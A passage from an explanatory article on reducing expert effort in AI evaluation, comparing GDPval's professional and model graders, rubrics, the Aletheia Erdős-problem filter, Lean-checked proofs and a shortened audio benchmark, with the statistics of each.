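so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. Ignoring the model's own time, checking pays off only if the win rate is above 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time and would have slowed people down.

### GDPval without the professionals

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It receives the request, the files, two pieces of work and a rubric. It agreed with professionals 66% of the time, five points below the rate at which professionals agreed with one another. Under the same assumptions as before, the gap in accuracy is seven points, since the automated grader would pick the better work 75% of the time and a single professional would do so 82% of the time.

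Agreement also varies by model. It is easy to reach when the model is weak, since a grader that always preferred the human's work would match professionals up to 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o. Agreement was lower for the stronger OpenAI models, which belong to the grader's own family. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, such as those requiring internet access or listening to sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for professionals. It would not help much as a supplement either, because at 66% agreement the statistical correction described earlier for automated raters would save only about a tenth of the human ratings.

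Several groups have nevertheless run GDPval without professional graders. The testing company Artificial Analysis maintains a leaderboard, GDPval-AA, that compares models with one another. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an early version with Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel replaced that single judge in June 2026, and the rating scale put human professionals at about 1,000 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the current version draws one of three judges for each comparison: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. It first spreads comparisons evenly, then favours pairs of models with similar ratings.

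Researchers have also used GDPval's tasks in other studies, with different rules. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. *RRSI* (2026) tests a way for agents to improve the software around them, and *BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' performance on tasks to predict how long those tasks take people.

| Study | Compares the model's work with | Grader |
|---|---|---|
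| Patwardhan and colleagues | A professional's | Three professionals per attempt |
| Artificial Analysis | Another model's | One of three models |
| *Joules-to-GDP* | A professional's | One model |
| *RRSI* | A professional's | Majority of three models, in both orders |
| *BRIDGE* | Nothing | One model, on a scale from 1 to 5 |

Scores from these versions are not interchangeable. The judge in *BRIDGE* never saw the professional's work, and the paper calls its scores "at best a proxy" for expert preferences. GDPval-AA now sets its scale by fixing one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points, so a rating does not directly measure how a model compares with a person. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed the top three models at 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856 points, with margins of 25 to 27 points each, so their order is unsettled even if the judges' verdicts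 are accepted.

There is little evidence on how closely the newer judges match professionals. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With such a small sample, the 95% interval is about 55% to 84%, so the judge could be worse than OpenAI's grader or considerably better. Three model judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, but that could be partly because models share preferences that professionals don't have.

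More encouragingly, *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. But it could check this only on tasks with known answers, and GDPval has no answer key.

### Writing the criteria once

With a rubric, experts list what a good answer must contain before any model is tested, and a model then checks each new system's answers against those criteria. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI, has 100 questions about long professional documents and 1,275 expert-written criteria. An answer passes only if it meets all of the criteria for its question. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first, at 33.2%.

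That low score is compatible with mostly correct answers. Tasks have about 13 criteria on average, and if answers had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, the score would be about 33%. Grading mistakes add up in the same way. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of satisfied criteria would reject about 12% of perfect answers.

Model graders seem better at checking criteria than at judging work as a whole. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, had two engineers label attempts at five tasks. Three model graders agreed with the first engineer on 85% to 86% of criteria, and the second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. In choosing the better of two attempts, Gemini 4 Argon matched the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, but GPT-6 Astra did so on only nine. The agreement on criteria may be somewhat inflated, because whenever the models agreed, the engineers saw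 their verdict before confirming or overturning it.

*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, reports that its best judge matched human raters on 91.1% of criteria. The judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.746, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. The study picked this judge from several combinations of model and prompt using the same 48 tasks, so the judge would probably do slightly worse on new tasks.

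A rubric can miss what experts care about most. Harvey, a company that makes legal AI, wrote a median of 55 criteria for each task in its benchmark. In its studies of human preferences, hallucinations (material the model had made up) were a main reason experts preferred one thorough answer to another. Artificial Analysis describes a new version of the benchmark that checks for hallucinations separately and gives no credit to work with a serious one. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase benchmark uses a rubric for verifiable results but compares submissions in pairs to judge the quality of analysis and presentation. How much expert time a rubric saves also depends on having a model apply it, because people can be slower at scoring than at comparing, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were.

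### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 still listed there as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team could not have read an attempt at every problem. Aletheia therefore checked its own solutions first, in ordinary mathematical prose, and gave the team only those that might be correct.

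| Stage | Number left | Share of graded solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Passed Aletheia's filter | 212 | |
| Clear enough to grade | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

The human review also began with a quick stage, in which mathematicians, most of them outside the relevant field, reduced the candidates to 27. Specialists then studied those closely and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a result was new.

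| | Readings | Per meaningful result | Per new result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 700 | 54 | 140 |
| With the filter | 212 | 16 | 42 |
| Close readings by specialists | 27 | 2 | 5 |

The filter saved 488 first readings, or 70%. The first row assumes that it rejected nothing useful, but nobody knows whether that is true because nobody read the rejected solutions. Reading everything would have produced more useful results per reading only if the filter had rejected at least 30 useful solutions, more than twice as many as it let through. Mathematicians could have checked this with a fairly small sample. If they had read 50 of the rejected solutions at random and found none useful, they could have been 95% confident that the filter had rejected fewer than 30 useful ones.

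Counting readings also understates the work of grading. Finding out whether a solution already existed in the literature and whether it answered the intended question was harder than judging its correctness, and took the longest. Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 answered a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Many of these misreadings arose because the team had not given Aletheia conventions that Bloom's site explains. Eight of the 13 meaningful solutions were already in the literature. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently did not know that it settled an Erdős problem.

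The number of new results fell from nine to five as the search continued, and Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, also gives five, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives four. The team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

### Proofs that a computer checks

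Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows and no referee has to read the argument. In August 2026, OpenAI published its Astra model's results on ten unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Each result came with a Lean certificate, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts. People still have to read the ten formal statements, and the definitions they use, to confirm that the statements express the original problems.

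A small error in the formal statement can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose a conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of different whole numbers have some property, and the formal version leaves out "different". Pairing each number with itself might then prove the formal version in one line, and Lean would rightly accept the proof.

In the Erdős study, even if Lean had caught all 137 flawed solutions, it would have passed the 63 correct ones, including the 50 that missed the point. People would still have had to check 63 statements to find 13 meaningful results, or about five per meaningful result instead of 16. Checking a statement would usually take less time than reading a proof, but it would not always be easy. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as the website gave it, and the website had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned only after consulting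 outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. He had stated it correctly in two others.

Formal proofs also take work, because someone has to translate the argument and any earlier theorems it relies on. Feng and colleagues note that Lean contains only a tiny share of the research literature, which limits what a system can build on. AI is reducing the work of translation. *From Solvers to Research* describes LeanMarathon, a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers without human help and left no gaps in the proofs. But a formal proof doesn't establish whether a theorem is new or interesting, and specialists in the Erdős study spent much of their time on those questions.

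### Fifty examples instead of 16,000

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) used a smaller audio test to save computation. The study first ran 18 audio models on 40 kinds of task, with 15,964 examples, which took about 1,520 GPU-hours and $2,400 in fees for commercial models. It then looked for a small set of examples that would give nearly the same scores.

Their best method for sets of 50 or more describes each example by its sound, its meaning, how well various models did on it, and whether it involves audio input or output. To choose a set of n examples, it groups all the examples into n clusters, picks the one nearest the centre of each cluster, and weights it by the cluster's size. To test this, they selected examples using 12 models and measured how well scores on those examples correlated with full scores for the other six models, repeating this 300 times.

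| Examples | Random | Most disagreement between models | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.856 | 0.716 | 0.934 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.756 | 0.963 |
| 200 | 0.959 | 0.804 | 0.977 |

Choosing the examples on which models' scores differed most was much worse than choosing at random. Each of these examples separates models well on its own, but a set of them may test the same few abilities repeatedly. Clustering helped most when the set was small. It needed 67 examples to reach a correlation of 0.95, compared with 164 for random selection, but unlike random selection, it requires first running a dozen models on the full benchmark.

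A correlation of 0.934 is high enough to distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank models with similar scores. If all the models' scores vary as much as those of the seven that people later rated, the typical error is about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The two best of those seven, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-audio, were 1.4 points apart on the full benchmark.

Each of the 776 people had one ten-minute conversation with one of the seven models and rated it from 1 to 6. Their overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.851 with scores on the full benchmark, and it correlated equally well with scores on the best set of 200 examples. This is unsurprising, because a small set chosen to reproduce the full scores also reproduces their faults. Seven models are too few to establish how well the benchmark predicts satisfaction in general, since the 95% interval for the 0.851 correlation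 runs from about 0.27 to 0.98.

A system that combined GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software ranked fifth of the seven on the benchmark but third with people. Dissatisfied users complained most often about robotic speech (43%), and only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition.

Gan and colleagues then fitted a weight to each example to predict satisfaction directly. With 100 examples, the predictions had a correlation of 0.978 with people's ratings, compared with 0.949 for the full benchmark. But each fit used ratings of six models, and the correlation included those six as well as the one left out. A formula with 100 weights can easily match six ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this inflates the figures, but report that the weighted sets also beat unweighted scores on the models left out.

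Asking people cost little more than running the full benchmark. At $2 per GPU-hour, the benchmark cost about $300 per model. The conversations took 129 hours in total, and at an assumed $15 an hour, participants' time cost about $280 per model, before recruitment and set-up. Rating a voice assistant takes no special training, so a developer can afford to ask users whether they are satisfied. The 50 examples are more useful for frequent checks during development, when recruiting a hundred people for every new version would be impractical.

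### What each saving leaves out

| Choice | Expert work that remains | What the result no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tasks (GDPval) | Up to 3,600 hours per model | How a model does in a single occupation |
| Filter before experts (Erdős problems) | 16 first readings per meaningful result | Good solutions that the filter rejected |
| Rubric applied by a model (GDP.pdf) | Writing 1,275 criteria once | Merits and faults that nobody listed |
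| Model graders (GDPval-AA) | None | Whether professionals would agree |
| Computer-checked proofs (Lean) | Reading each statement | Whether the theorem is new or interesting |
| Selected examples (audio models) | None | Small differences, and whatever the full test missed |

A company deciding whether to let a model do its accounting needs accountants to judge the model's work on accounting tasks. GDPval's five public tasks per occupation are too few, and ratings from model judges do not provide accountants' judgments. The company could write 50 tasks of its own and have an accountant compare the model's work with a colleague's on each. At 109 minutes per comparison, this would take about 91 hours, far less than the 3,600 that OpenAI's design needs for all 44 occupations. The standard error of the model's win rate would be about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model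 that usually loses from one that usually wins.

Developers who combine several checks can also save expert time by changing their order. In the Erdős study, mathematicians first looked for errors in the proofs and only later checked whether each solution addressed the right problem. If misreadings were as common among the flawed solutions as among the correct ones, checking the interpretation first would have left only about 44 of the 212 proofs to read. This order saves time only when misreadings are quick to spot. Some in the study were subtle enough to take considerable effort, and for those it would have been faster to look for an error in the proof first.
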